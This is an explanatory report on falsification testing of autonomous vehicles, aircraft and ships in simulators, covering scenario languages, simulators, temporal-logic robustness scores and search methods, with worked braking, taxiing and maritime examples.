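# Counterexample-guided testing of autonomous systems in simulators: finding safety violations and training on them

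## The loop, the scenarios and the simulator

Counterexample-guided testing is a method for finding and repairing faults in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, ships, aircraft and software agents. A search program runs the system in a simulator many times under varying circumstances and looks for runs where the system breaks a stated safety rule. Engineers work out why it failed, retrain or repair the system, and repeat the search on the new version.

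The search is called *falsification*. The *system under test* is the controller, neural network or complete vehicle software whose safety is in question. A *scenario* is one fully specified situation, including the starting positions, the weather and what the other road users or vessels do. Running a scenario produces a *trajectory*, a record of what the system and its surroundings did over time. A *safety property* is a precise condition that every trajectory must meet, such as never coming within 2.5 metres of a pedestrian. A *counterexample* is a scenario whose trajectory breaks the safety property.

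*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formulates falsification as finding x such that f(x) ∉ ψ. Here x is a sequence of disturbances (gusts of wind, a pedestrian's steps), f is the simulation that turns them into a trajectory, and ψ is the set of trajectories that satisfy the property. Falsification needs no model of how often each disturbance occurs, so a counterexample may be a one-in-a-billion event. Finding the most likely failure, or estimating the probability of failure, does require such a model.

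### Why search for failures

The stronger alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its safety property in every scenario. Researchers have proved the safety of modest systems such as adaptive cruise controllers, which hold a car at a set distance behind the one in front, and small neural networks can be verified by analyzing their weights directly. But a proof has to account for every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for that. For networks that interpret camera images, there is also no clear statement to prove, because nobody knows how to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by stating the property for the whole vehicle (it does not hit anyone) and leaving the network's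 own output unspecified.

Falsification can treat the system as a black box, running it on a scenario and observing what it does. A safety property says that some bad event never happens, so a single trajectory in which the event happens disproves it. A property that says some good event eventually happens can't be disproved so simply, because the event may still happen later.

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that a system is safe. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe verification as a best-effort search for a proof and falsification as a best-effort search for a counterexample, and either can end without an answer. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, accordingly class falsification among the methods that give weaker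 guarantees than proof. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines proofs about some components with tests of others. On two example systems, this gave a stronger result for the same testing budget, provided its assumptions about the components hold.

### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears d metres ahead. The car reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at a constant 8 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, here 400/16 = 25 m, so the car needs 35 m to stop. If d = 30, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 50 m and the car needs 60 m to stop.

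Suppose a tester varies d between 20 and 100 m and the deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s². These ranges define the *scenario space*, the set of scenarios the search can choose from. The safety property is that the car stops short of the obstacle. A *robustness score* measures the margin by which a trajectory meets the property (positive) or breaks it (negative). A natural choice here is d minus the stopping distance.

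Finding this car's failures requires no search, because they are exactly the scenarios with d < 10 + 200/a. A real car has no such formula. The half-second reaction time stands for the time a neural network takes to recognise the obstacle, which may change with the light, the obstacle's colour and the background, so the only way to learn the stopping distance is to run the car.

### One turn of the loop

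The tester writes down the scenario space and the safety property. The sampler, the part of the program that picks scenarios, starts with, say, an obstacle at 80 m on a dry road. The simulator runs this scenario, and a monitor scores the trajectory by the distance to spare, here 45 m. Moving the obstacle to 50 m lowers the score to 15 m, so a sampler that uses the score will keep the obstacle near and try worse grip. With the obstacle at 50 m and grip reduced to 4 m/s², the score is −10 m, and the search has found its first counterexample.

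The program stores the scenario and its score in a table and continues testing, because one failure is rarely enough to reveal the cause. After some hundreds of runs, the table shows that failures at longer distances all come from wet roads. The engineers might respond by making the car slow to 15 m/s in the wet. It then needs 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 m to stop at 4 m/s², so it passes the old counterexample at 50 m. The search then starts again on the changed car, which can now also fail by mistaking a wet road for a dry one.

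VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, implements this loop. It has a description of the scenario space, a set of samplers (only some of which use the scores of earlier runs), a monitor, and an "error table" of failures for later analysis. VerifAI sends a scenario over a network connection to the simulator, which is a separate program, and gets a trajectory back, so it can drive many simulators without access to their internals.

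Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system went through the full loop in 2020. A neural network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steers by that estimate. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) described the scenario space with six parameters: the aircraft's starting position (two numbers) and heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Because they let the aircraft start up to 8 m from the centreline, they relaxed the requirement to give the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there. They also chose the parameter ranges so that an aircraft steering correctly could always meet the relaxed requirement.

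Each run lasted 30 simulated seconds. The aircraft met the property in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 randomly chosen scenarios, and in 9.1% it left the runway. Boeing had not told the Berkeley team which images had trained the network, so the team could not have deliberately chosen conditions missing from those images. The team then used the table of runs to identify several causes of the failures, including the aircraft's own shadow, retrained the network and searched again.

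The 55.2% figure applies to the test conditions, not to how the aircraft would likely perform at an airport. The team spread starting positions evenly over 16 m of runway width and up to 30° of misalignment, whereas a real aircraft would presumably start near the line most of the time. The *operating distribution* is how often each scenario would occur in real use, and a falsification search doesn't need to follow it.

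### Describing scenarios

The simplest way to describe a scenario is with a list of ranges. In an example from VerifAI's *Basic Usage* guide, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. The car's cruising speed ranges from 10 to 20 and its reaction time from 0.7 to 1.0. There are also ranges for the broken-down vehicle's colour and angle, and for small shifts in the cones. The sampler picks a value from each range, and the guide's settings stop the search after 1,000 runs.

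Independent ranges work badly once a scene has many objects. If a tester draws positions and headings for twelve cars at random, most will face sideways or overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduces a programming language to deal with this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each execution draws one scene from it. The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the viewer and up to 10 m to either side. Scenic uses defaults for anything the tester leaves out, so the car faces along the road. It discards any scene in which objects overlap or lie outside the map, and the tester can add further requirements, including soft ones that need to hold only with a given probability.

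In Scenic, a tester can also give a vehicle a behaviour to follow after the simulation starts, such as keeping to its lane and braking hard whenever anything comes within 5 m. At each time step, Scenic collects the actions from all the behaviours, passes them to the simulator, and reads back the new positions. Another command, `mutate`, adds random noise to a scene copied from real life, so a tester can quickly turn one known failure into a set of similar ones.

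Scenic originally sampled from a fixed distribution, which limited its use for falsification because the results of earlier runs could not influence later ones. The TaxiNet team removed this limit by letting a program leave selected values to an outside sampler such as VerifAI's. Current programs combine both methods. In an example from *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), the program picks the intersection at random, while VerifAI controls the cars' speeds, the braking force and the distance at which the tested car starts to brake.

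Real accidents are a good source of such programs. Dreossi and colleagues wrote one for a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit an autonomous car hidden behind two lanes of stopped traffic. Varying the starting positions let them work out how much warning a "smart intersection" would have to give for the car to avoid the crash reliably. A language model can now do much of the writing. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns police crash reports into Scenic programs and draws 2,000 random variants of each while keeping the geometry of the crash. One case is a driver who fell asleep and drifted over the centreline.

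A stationary obstacle can be described by one number, but the acceleration of a car ahead has a value at every instant, and no sampler can choose infinitely many values. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe the usual solution for inputs that change throughout a run. The tester marks a few control points along the time axis, the sampler picks a value at each, and the program fills in the rest by holding each value until the next point or by drawing a curve through them. With a control point every two seconds, ten seconds of acceleration takes five numbers. But if each value is held for two seconds, the scenario space excludes a half-second of sharp braking, so no search will find the failure it causes.

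Recorded traffic is a more lifelike starting point. Waymax, a simulator from the self-driving company Waymo, draws on more than 100,000 nine-second recordings of real streets. It sets up the scene from the first second of a recording and lets the user choose which vehicles to control (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023, *Waymax*). A tester can therefore make one vehicle cut in earlier or brake harder than it really did, while the others move as recorded.

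A replayed vehicle cannot react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind hits it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared replayed with reactive traffic in *AETHER* and found that replay inflates the collision rate while undercounting the collisions that the tested car itself causes. A tester who stores every collision as a counterexample would therefore fill the table with collisions that the tested car did not cause. Waymax can instead move the other cars by a standard car-following rule, which keeps each on its recorded path but adjusts its speed to the gap in front.

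### What the simulator computes

Waymo's engineers run their recordings in two ways, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022). An open-loop run gives the software one moment from a recording and checks its response. A closed-loop run starts at such a moment and continues on simulated data, so each action changes the software's next input. Falsification of a driving system generally needs the closed loop because small errors can compound. A small steering error may be harmless at first, but it moves the car, so the next camera image is taken from the wrong place and the next decision can be worse.

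*DecoupleGS* (2026) sets out one pass through a closed loop as an algorithm. The simulator renders what the car's cameras would see. The *policy*, the learned rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it observes, turns those images into a planned path. A simplified model of steering and motion moves the car along the path, and every other vehicle adjusts its speed or lane in response to its neighbours, including the tested car. The simulator then updates the scene for the next pass and records how close the car came to a collision. In the competition that *Lao Siji* (2026) was built for, NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim runs ten passes per simulated second. At that rate, the car in the braking example moves 2 m per pass, and its reaction time lasts five passes.

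Rendering images is optional. Waymax omits it and represents a scene by positions, headings, speeds, the outlines of vehicles and people, and the colours of traffic lights. A collision is an overlap of two outlines seen from above. These are enough for the braking example and for testing how a car plans its route through traffic. Fu and colleagues measured less than a millisecond per step for one scene on a graphics processor.

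Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to run the traffic cone scenario with rendered images, and found that the neural network failed to detect the cones if the car behind them was orange. The tested car then changed lanes too late and crashed. A simulator that modeled only positions would have given the controller the exact location of every cone, so the test would have missed this fault.

Simulators produce images in three main ways. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, uses a game engine. Its server computes the physics and draws the scene, while the driving software connects as a client that sends commands and receives sensor readings. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the physics includes details such as tyre friction and suspension. The tester controls everything, but the images look synthetic.

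Reconstruction builds a three-dimensional model from images recorded on a real drive and renders it from the tested car's current position. The rendered images are far more realistic, but they degrade as the car strays from the recorded route, so Li and colleagues mark each step as trustworthy or not based on how far the car has strayed.

In the newest simulators, a neural network generates each image from the previous ones and the car's latest action. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) can replace AlpaSim's reconstructed images with generated ones, while separate programs still handle traffic and physics. *X-World 1.6* (2026) starts from a recording of the moments before a failure and lets the policy drive from there to see whether the failure recurs. Li and colleagues object that generated scenes can be inconsistent from one moment to the next and can contain things that were never there. This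 report discusses later whether failures found in any of these simulators would happen on a real road.

Rendering also takes time, which limits how many scenarios a search can try. *FlowSim* (2026) skips the images and predicts the driving network's internal representation of the scene, taking 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. A search the size of the TaxiNet one, with 4,000 runs of 30 seconds at ten steps per second, has 1.2 million steps. Run one after another, they would take about 17 hours at 0.05 seconds per step, or 20 minutes at a millisecond per step.

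Most of these tools are for cars. Scenic also connects to the robotics simulator Webots and to the flight simulator X-Plane, which rendered the runway and computed the aircraft's motion in the TaxiNet study. *AutonomyLens* (2026) finds the common platforms only partly adequate for drones and vessels, because some simulate sensors well but cannot describe environmental conditions that change during a mission, such as wind and currents.

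### Where the loop came from

The idea of using a design's own counterexamples to improve it comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Course slides from the University of Washington trace counterexample-guided inductive synthesis to a 2006 paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues. The programmer supplies a program with gaps, and the computer fills them in. Solar-Lezama's *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* gives an example in which the gap is a constant, written ??, and x × ?? must equal x + x for every x.

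The synthesizer looks for a value that works on a short list of inputs. If the list holds only x = 0, any constant works, and the synthesizer may guess 5. A validator then checks the guess against all inputs up to some bound and returns one that fails, say x = 1, where the result is 5 instead of 2. That input joins the list. Only 2 works for both inputs, and the validator finds no more failing inputs. Solar-Lezama's insight was that being correct on a few well-chosen inputs is often enough to guarantee that a program is correct on all inputs.

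Solar-Lezama's validator can prove a candidate correct within its bounds, and the loop can stop when it does. The version for autonomous systems has the same structure, but a search through simulations provides no such stopping signal. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) allows for this, noting that the part that finds counterexamples need not be able to certify correctness.

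The search methods came from control engineering. Also in 2006, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas showed how to attach a robustness score to a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the distance always stays above 2 m". This replaced a true-or-false result with a number that an optimiser could lower. The tools S-TaLiRo and Breach implemented this method, and one early use was testing the artificial pancreas, a controller that doses insulin automatically and can injure a patient by giving too much or too little.

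Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia extended falsification to systems with machine-learning components in 2017. Two years later, VerifAI combined search, failure analysis and retraining in one tool with a single description of the scenario space. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) returns the loop to software. An AI agent repairs code, and each accepted counterexample records both the rule the repair must respect and a known bad repair that the checks must reject.

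## Stating a safety property and scoring a run

The rule in the braking example, that the car stops short of the obstacle, is easy to state in English. Other rules involve deadlines and the order of events. The taxiing aircraft has ten seconds to reach the centreline and must then stay near it, and a ship on a crossing course with another must turn within a set time. An English version of these rules can easily be unclear about when the time limit begins or how long the aircraft must stay near the centreline. Testers therefore write such rules as formulas in a temporal logic. A program can check a formula against a trajectory and compute a robustness score.

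### Signal temporal logic

The smallest unit of signal temporal logic is a condition on measured quantities at one instant, written as a function that must be positive. For "the speed is below 30 m/s", the function is 30 minus the speed. The words *and*, *or* and *not* combine conditions, and three operators specify when they must hold. *Always* requires a condition to hold throughout a time window. *Eventually* requires it to hold at least once in the window. *Until* requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true, as in "stay below 15 m/s until the car has passed the roadworks". Window times are relative to the moment of evaluation, so always[0,10] covers the next ten seconds.

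The score follows the same structure. In the table, A and B stand for any conditions or formulas, and t is the time at which they are evaluated.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Score at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f > 0 | f is positive at t | the value of f at t |
| not A | A does not hold | the score of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two scores |
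| always[a,b] A | A holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | the lowest score of A in that window |
| eventually[a,b] A | A holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | the highest score of A in that window |
| A until[a,b] B | B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds at every moment before it | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score before then; the score is the largest of these |

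"If A then B" is shorthand for "(not A) or B", so its score is the larger of B's score and the negative of A's.

Metric temporal logic, which Koymans introduced in 1990, has the same operators but attaches each basic condition to a set of permitted states. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas) defined the score for this logic, using the distance from the current state to the edge of the set as the basic margin. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restated the score for signal temporal logic in the form above. Testers rarely need to program the score themselves, since standalone monitors such as the one by Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) compute it from a formula and a recorded run.

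Signal temporal logic can't express some reasonable rules. For example, checking "The car spends no more than five seconds in total outside its lane" requires adding up time across separate episodes, which none of the operators can do. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for this.

### Scoring two examples by hand

In the braking example, the measured quantity is the gap between car and obstacle, and the rule is always (gap > 0). The score is the smallest gap during the run. On a dry road the car travels 35 m before it stops, so an obstacle at distance d gives a score of d − 35. The score is 15 m for an obstacle at 50 m, 0 for one at 35 m, and −5 m for one at 30 m. A negative score is possible only if the simulator lets the car drive on through the obstacle. If the run ends at impact, the gap never goes below zero, and a light touch gets the same score as a crash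 at full speed.

A run that scores zero may have either met or broken the rule. A car that stops exactly at the obstacle scores 0 under both "gap > 0" and "gap ≥ 0", but it breaks the first rule and meets the second.

The size of the score also shows how much the gap can change without changing the verdict. If a run scores 15 m, any other run whose gap differs from this one's by less than 15 m at every instant is guaranteed the same verdict. So if the simulated gap always differs from the real one by less than 15 m, the real car stops in time too. The guarantee doesn't cover a wet road, because the car then needs 60 m to stop and ends up 25 m further on.

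The aircraft's rule nests "always" inside "eventually": eventually[0,10] always (distance from the line < 1.5 m), where "always" runs to the end of the recording. Here is a made-up run of 16 seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from line (m) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Margin (1.5 − distance) | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
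| Lowest margin from here on | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The bottom row is the score of the "always" part at each moment. "Eventually[0,10]" takes the highest value in that row up to 10 seconds, which is 0.8 m. If a gust pushed the aircraft 1.9 m off the line at 14 seconds, the margin there would become −0.4 m, and so would every entry in the bottom row from 6 to 14 seconds and the run's score.

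The highest value is always the one at 10 seconds, because a later start leaves fewer moments at which something can go wrong. The rule is therefore equivalent to the simpler always[10,16] (distance < 1.5 m). An aircraft that settles on the line after three seconds can get the same score as one that only just makes the deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) gives a similar example in which two cars must reach 80 km/h within ten seconds, and one does so early and the other at the last moment. For such rules, Donzé and Maler define a second score that measures how many seconds events could shift before the verdict changed.

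### Why a score helps a search

In the search described earlier, the sampler kept the obstacle near because moving it closer had lowered the score. With only pass/fail results, the runs at 80 m and 50 m would both pass, so the sampler would have nothing to guide its search until a run happened to fail.

Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020), in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, compared the ordinary score with a pass/fail score, which took one value for every pass and another for every failure. They used 19 requirements for six simulated systems, including an automatic transmission, a fuel controller and an aircraft's collision avoidance. With each score, they gave each of four search methods 50 attempts per requirement, with at most 300 simulations per attempt. Averaged over the requirements, the methods found a violation in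 68 to 76% of attempts with the ordinary score and in 42 to 71% with the pass/fail score. Choosing scenarios at random found a violation in 66% of attempts.

That advantage over random testing is modest and comes mostly from a few hard requirements. On one transmission requirement, the methods succeeded in 52 to 100% of attempts with the score, in at most 6% with pass/fail, and never with random sampling. On most of the other transmission requirements, random sampling succeeded nearly every time, so the score had little to improve. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern. Its score-guided search broke one hard transmission property in 51 of 100 attempts, while random sampling never broke it, but random sampling did slightly better on two easy properties.

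A score can also lead a search away from the failures. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small system that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and whose output must never be negative. The output is negative only when both inputs are at least 0.9. Everywhere else it is positive and shrinks as the inputs shrink, from about 14 next to the failing corner to 4 at the opposite corner. A search that follows the score heads for the wrong corner, and it found the failure in only 3 of 20 attempts. The pass/fail search found it in all 20. The failing corner covers 1% of the scenario space, so a search that scatters its 1,000 permitted runs is almost certain to land in it.

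The score also doesn't help much when a rule mentions only discrete states. The rule "the transmission does not reach fourth gear in the first five seconds" has no natural margin, since the car is either in fourth gear or not. In the same study, the search found a violation of this rule in 17 of 20 attempts with the score and in 16 with pass/fail.

### Quantities on different scales

Suppose a rule requires the engine to stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car below 120 km/h. At 4,300 rpm and 60 km/h the margins are 200 and 60, and the score is the smaller margin, 60. The road speed determines the score even though it is only half its limit and the engine is within 5% of its own. Raising the engine speed to 4,400 rpm brings the car closer to breaking the rule but leaves the score at 60. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this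 the scale problem and points out that the choice of units alone can make a search succeed or fail.

Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019) showed this on a simulated engine in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*. Their rule was that if the accelerator pedal jumps by more than 10 degrees, the air-to-fuel ratio must stay within 1% of its target for the next two seconds. The search found a violation when the pedal angle was in degrees. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, so that 10 degrees became 0.028. This did not change the rule's meaning, but the score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 iterations. Whenever the pedal was still, the "if" part was false by exactly 0.028, and this margin set the score however large the jumps were. When they left the pedal's margin out of the score, the search found a violation after 88 iterations.

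One remedy is to convert every margin to time. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) does this for ships by dividing distances by the ship's top speed (15 m/s), angles by its fastest turn rate (0.015 radians per second) and speed differences by its greatest acceleration (0.12 m/s²). A margin of 1,500 m becomes 100 seconds, 20 degrees becomes 23 seconds, and 3 m/s becomes 25 seconds. Each time is roughly how long the ships would need, in the worst case, to cross that limit. The condition with the smallest margin is then the one that could fail soonest, so a search should work on it.

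Where no such top speeds exist, a tester can divide each margin by the range its quantity can take. The tester has to do this separately for each part of the rule. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which a speed margin of 45 shrinks to 0.02 when divided by a range that also covers engine revolutions. The result looks like a near-failure, although the speed is far from its limit.

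Even with good units, the minimum depends on only one part of a rule at a time. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues tried combining two positive margins x and y as 1/(1/x + 1/y) instead. Margins of 2 and 2 give 1, and lowering either margin lowers the result. On a transmission rule with five conditions, this raised the number of successful attempts from 4 to 15 out of 20. On other rules it did worse than the minimum, and they found no way to tell in advance which method would suit a black-box system.

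### If-then rules that never apply

An if-then rule holds automatically in any run where its "if" condition is never met, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. This matters most for traffic rules, which typically apply only in particular encounters.

The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGs, say which of two ships must give way and which must hold its course. Müller and colleagues test the give-way duty in three situations: crossing, meeting head-on and overtaking. For a crossing, their formula amounts to this:

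always (if a crossing encounter begins and lasts 60 seconds, then eventually[60,135] the ship has turned by at least 20 degrees, and eventually[60,210] the two are no longer on a collision course).

An encounter counts as a crossing if the other ship lies in a certain sector, its heading falls in a certain range, and circles of 900 m radius around the two ships would overlap within seven minutes if both kept their course and speed.

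A ship that never meets another ship automatically complies with a rule about encounters, so a high compliance rate may come mostly from scenarios where the rule didn't apply. A controller trained on random traffic complied in 95.7% of randomly generated scenarios, but the rule applied in only 21% of them, and the controller complied in 78.3% of those. The ordinary score has the same problem because it is the larger of two margins. A high value may mean that the ship turned in good time or that it had nothing to turn away from.

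Ferrère and colleagues solve this by declaring which signals are the system's inputs and which are its outputs, and scoring the two separately. In their example, a request is a signal of at least 4, and the system must answer within two time units with a grant signal of at least 4. In one run, the requests peak at 5 but the grants peak at only 1. The ordinary score is −1 because lowering the requests by 1 would leave none to answer, so the score doesn't measure how badly the system responded.

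The *output score* treats the inputs as fixed. Every input condition counts as plus infinity if it is true and minus infinity if it is false, so its margin can't determine the score. The run above then scores −3, the amount by which the grants fell short. If the requests never exceed 2, the output score is infinite, which marks the run as vacuous, and a separate *input score* of 2 measures how far the requests were from triggering the rule. In the engine test, a pedal jump of 9.95 degrees doesn't trigger the 10-degree rule. The ordinary score for that run was 0.08, which could be mistaken for a near miss, whereas the output score was infinite.

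With two scores, a search can work in two stages. While a scenario has no encounter, the ship search lowers the input score, which brings the ships closer to one. Once an encounter occurs, the search lowers the output score, which makes the tested ship's response worse. Müller and colleagues add a large constant to the score of every vacuous run (one without an encounter), so that every scenario with an encounter ranks ahead of those without one.

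Inputs and outputs are harder to separate for ships than for pedals. Whether an encounter arises depends on both ships, including the one under test, so Müller and colleagues divide the conditions by which half of the rule they appear in. A controller can still avoid violating the rule by steering well away from other ships, so they also report how often the rule applied.

Separate scores give the search better information but don't guarantee that it will find a violation. Ferrère and colleagues also tested a controller for a hydrogen fuel cell, where a yes/no flag in the "if" part held the ordinary score at 0.5 for long stretches. The output score varied with the controller's behaviour, but neither search found a violation.

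### Rules that record the wrong events

A formula can also fail to express what its author meant. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification* (2016) reports that a few of the rules users wrote in a usability test of a graphical tool for writing such formulas were wrong. Industrial rules are hard to check by eye. When Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues translated Volvo's requirements for an electric motor into signal temporal logic, the formulas averaged 61 operators, and the longest had 336.

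A correctly written rule may still count harmless events as violations. If the rule is that a car never comes within 2.5 m of a pedestrian, someone walking past a car waiting at a red light causes a violation, although nobody is in danger. The tester can restrict the rule to moments when the car is moving: always (if the speed is above 1 m/s, then the distance is above 2.5 m). A car that never sets off satisfies this rule vacuously, so the tester also needs to check that the car gets to its destination.

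The restricted rule still counts it as a violation when a pedestrian runs into the side of a passing car. Making the other party behave recklessly is often the easiest way to lower the score, so a search that can control the pedestrian will produce many such cases, which reveal little about the car.

The remedy is to make the other party follow rules too. In the ship study, the search controls the second ship but must keep it within the COLREGs. Once a crossing or overtaking encounter begins, the second ship must hold its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, it must turn about 20 degrees to starboard within 75 seconds, hold the new course for another 75 seconds, and then return to its original course. If the tested ship then breaks its own rule, the violation cannot be the result of the search making the second ship break the COLREGs.

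A scenario is *solvable* if at least one policy could get through it safely, and it may be unsolvable even when all the other agents behave lawfully. Müller and colleagues use only two ships for this reason. With a third, the tested ship may have to hold its course for a vessel that is overtaking it while giving way to one that is crossing, so whatever it does breaks a rule. They note that the two-ship rules don't simply extend to busier waters, and that proving a set of rules satisfiable is difficult even for simplified ships.

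The braking example has unsolvable scenarios too. At 20 m/s with full grip, the car needs 25 m to brake even if it reacts instantly, so no controller could stop in time for an obstacle that appears at 20 m. The tester can remove such scenarios by raising the lower limit on d, as the taxiing team did with its own parameter ranges. But if the car could have detected that its view was blocked, it may have been approaching too fast. To test for that, the tester has to start the scenario earlier, while the car can still slow down.

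## Searching for a violation

A falsification search looks for the scenario x whose trajectory f(x) has the lowest robustness score ρ(f(x)). The search can stop at the first negative score, even if worse failures exist.

With a formula for the score, a program could calculate the slope and follow it downhill, but a black-box simulator returns only the score. The score may also have *local minima*, which are scenarios that score lower than all similar ones but aren't failures. A search that only moves downhill gets stuck there. Corso and colleagues also point out that the space of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the length of the run. In one standard test problem, the search sets a car's throttle and brake 20 times each. Trying every combination of just the highest and lowest values for these 40 settings would take 2⁴⁰ runs, or about a trillion.

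### Sampling without the score

Uniform random sampling needs only the range of each scenario parameter and a pass/fail verdict for each run. If a fraction p of the scenario space fails, finding a failure takes 1/p runs on average. In the braking example, where obstacles are at 20 to 100 m and grip is 4 to 8 m/s², 31% of the space fails, so finding a failure takes about three runs on average. If only a millionth of the space failed, it would take a million.

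Random points form clumps and leave gaps. A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points in which each new point falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. It sets the obstacle's distance at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on of the way through its range, and the grip at 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on through its own. In the first scenario, the obstacle is at 60 m and the grip is 5.3 m/s², and the car doesn't hit the obstacle. In the fourth, the obstacle is at 30 m and the grip is 5.8 m/s², and the car hits it.

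The testing tool Breach also tries extreme inputs, because systems often fail there. In the set-up that Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, Breach first runs up to 64 scenarios in which every input is at its maximum or minimum. It then adds Halton points to reach a total of 100 runs, before starting a score-guided search from the most promising scenarios.

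None of these samplers uses earlier scores to decide where to sample next. With 40 settings to choose, any practical number of points leaves almost all of the space untested.

### Moving towards lower scores

*Simulated annealing* keeps one current scenario and repeatedly tries a random change to it. The search accepts any change that lowers the score, and accepts a change that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), which lets it escape a local minimum. Suppose moving the obstacle from 50 m to 55 m on a dry road raises the score from 15 to 20. With β = 0.1 the search accepts this change 61% of the time, and with β = 1 less than 1% of the time. The usual schedule raises β as the search goes on, so the search becomes less likely to accept worse scenarios.

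The method needs only the score. It can take many runs because it uses only the current scenario and nothing learned from earlier ones. It also tends to propose changes that put the scenario outside the permitted ranges. Corso and colleagues describe a fix in which the search picks a random direction, calculates how far it can go before reaching a limit, and picks a point within that distance.

The *cross-entropy method* works with a probability distribution over scenarios instead of a single scenario. Each round, it draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the lowest-scoring few (Corso and colleagues give 1 to 20% as the usual range), and fits a new distribution to them. Here are two made-up rounds on the braking example. The road is dry, so the score is d − 35, and the first distribution is a bell curve centred on 70 m with a standard deviation of 15 m. Each round draws 50 distances and keeps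 the five with the lowest scores.

| Round | Mean of d (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Chance that one draw fails | Five lowest draws (m) | Their scores (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 15 | 1% | 36, 42, 46, 48, 50 | 1, 7, 11, 13, 15 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 5.0 | 3% | 33, 34, 36, 37, 38 | −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 35.6 | 1.9 | 37% | | |

The mean and standard deviation in each row come from the five draws kept in the row above. Round 1 finds no failures, but its near misses guide the sampling in round 2. Round 2 finds two failures, and more than a third of the draws in round 3 would fail.

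The method's main danger is that the standard deviation shrinks quickly. With large batches, each round moves the mean down by about 1.75 standard deviations and cuts the standard deviation to about 41% of its previous value. If the standard deviation starts at 15 m, the mean can fall by 26 m, then 11 m, then 4.5 m, and never by more than 45 m in total. A search whose mean starts at 85 m would settle near 40 m, among scenarios the car survives. A wider starting distribution avoids this. A single bell curve also cannot cover two separate kinds of failure, so the search usually settles on one of them. A weighted version of the method helps estimate how often a system would fail in use.

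*Evolutionary algorithms* also keep a population of scenarios. They combine low-scoring ones, for example by joining the first half of one to the second half of another, and make random changes to the results. Corso and colleagues note that these algorithms rely largely on rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to reach the minimum, but can work well in very large scenario spaces.

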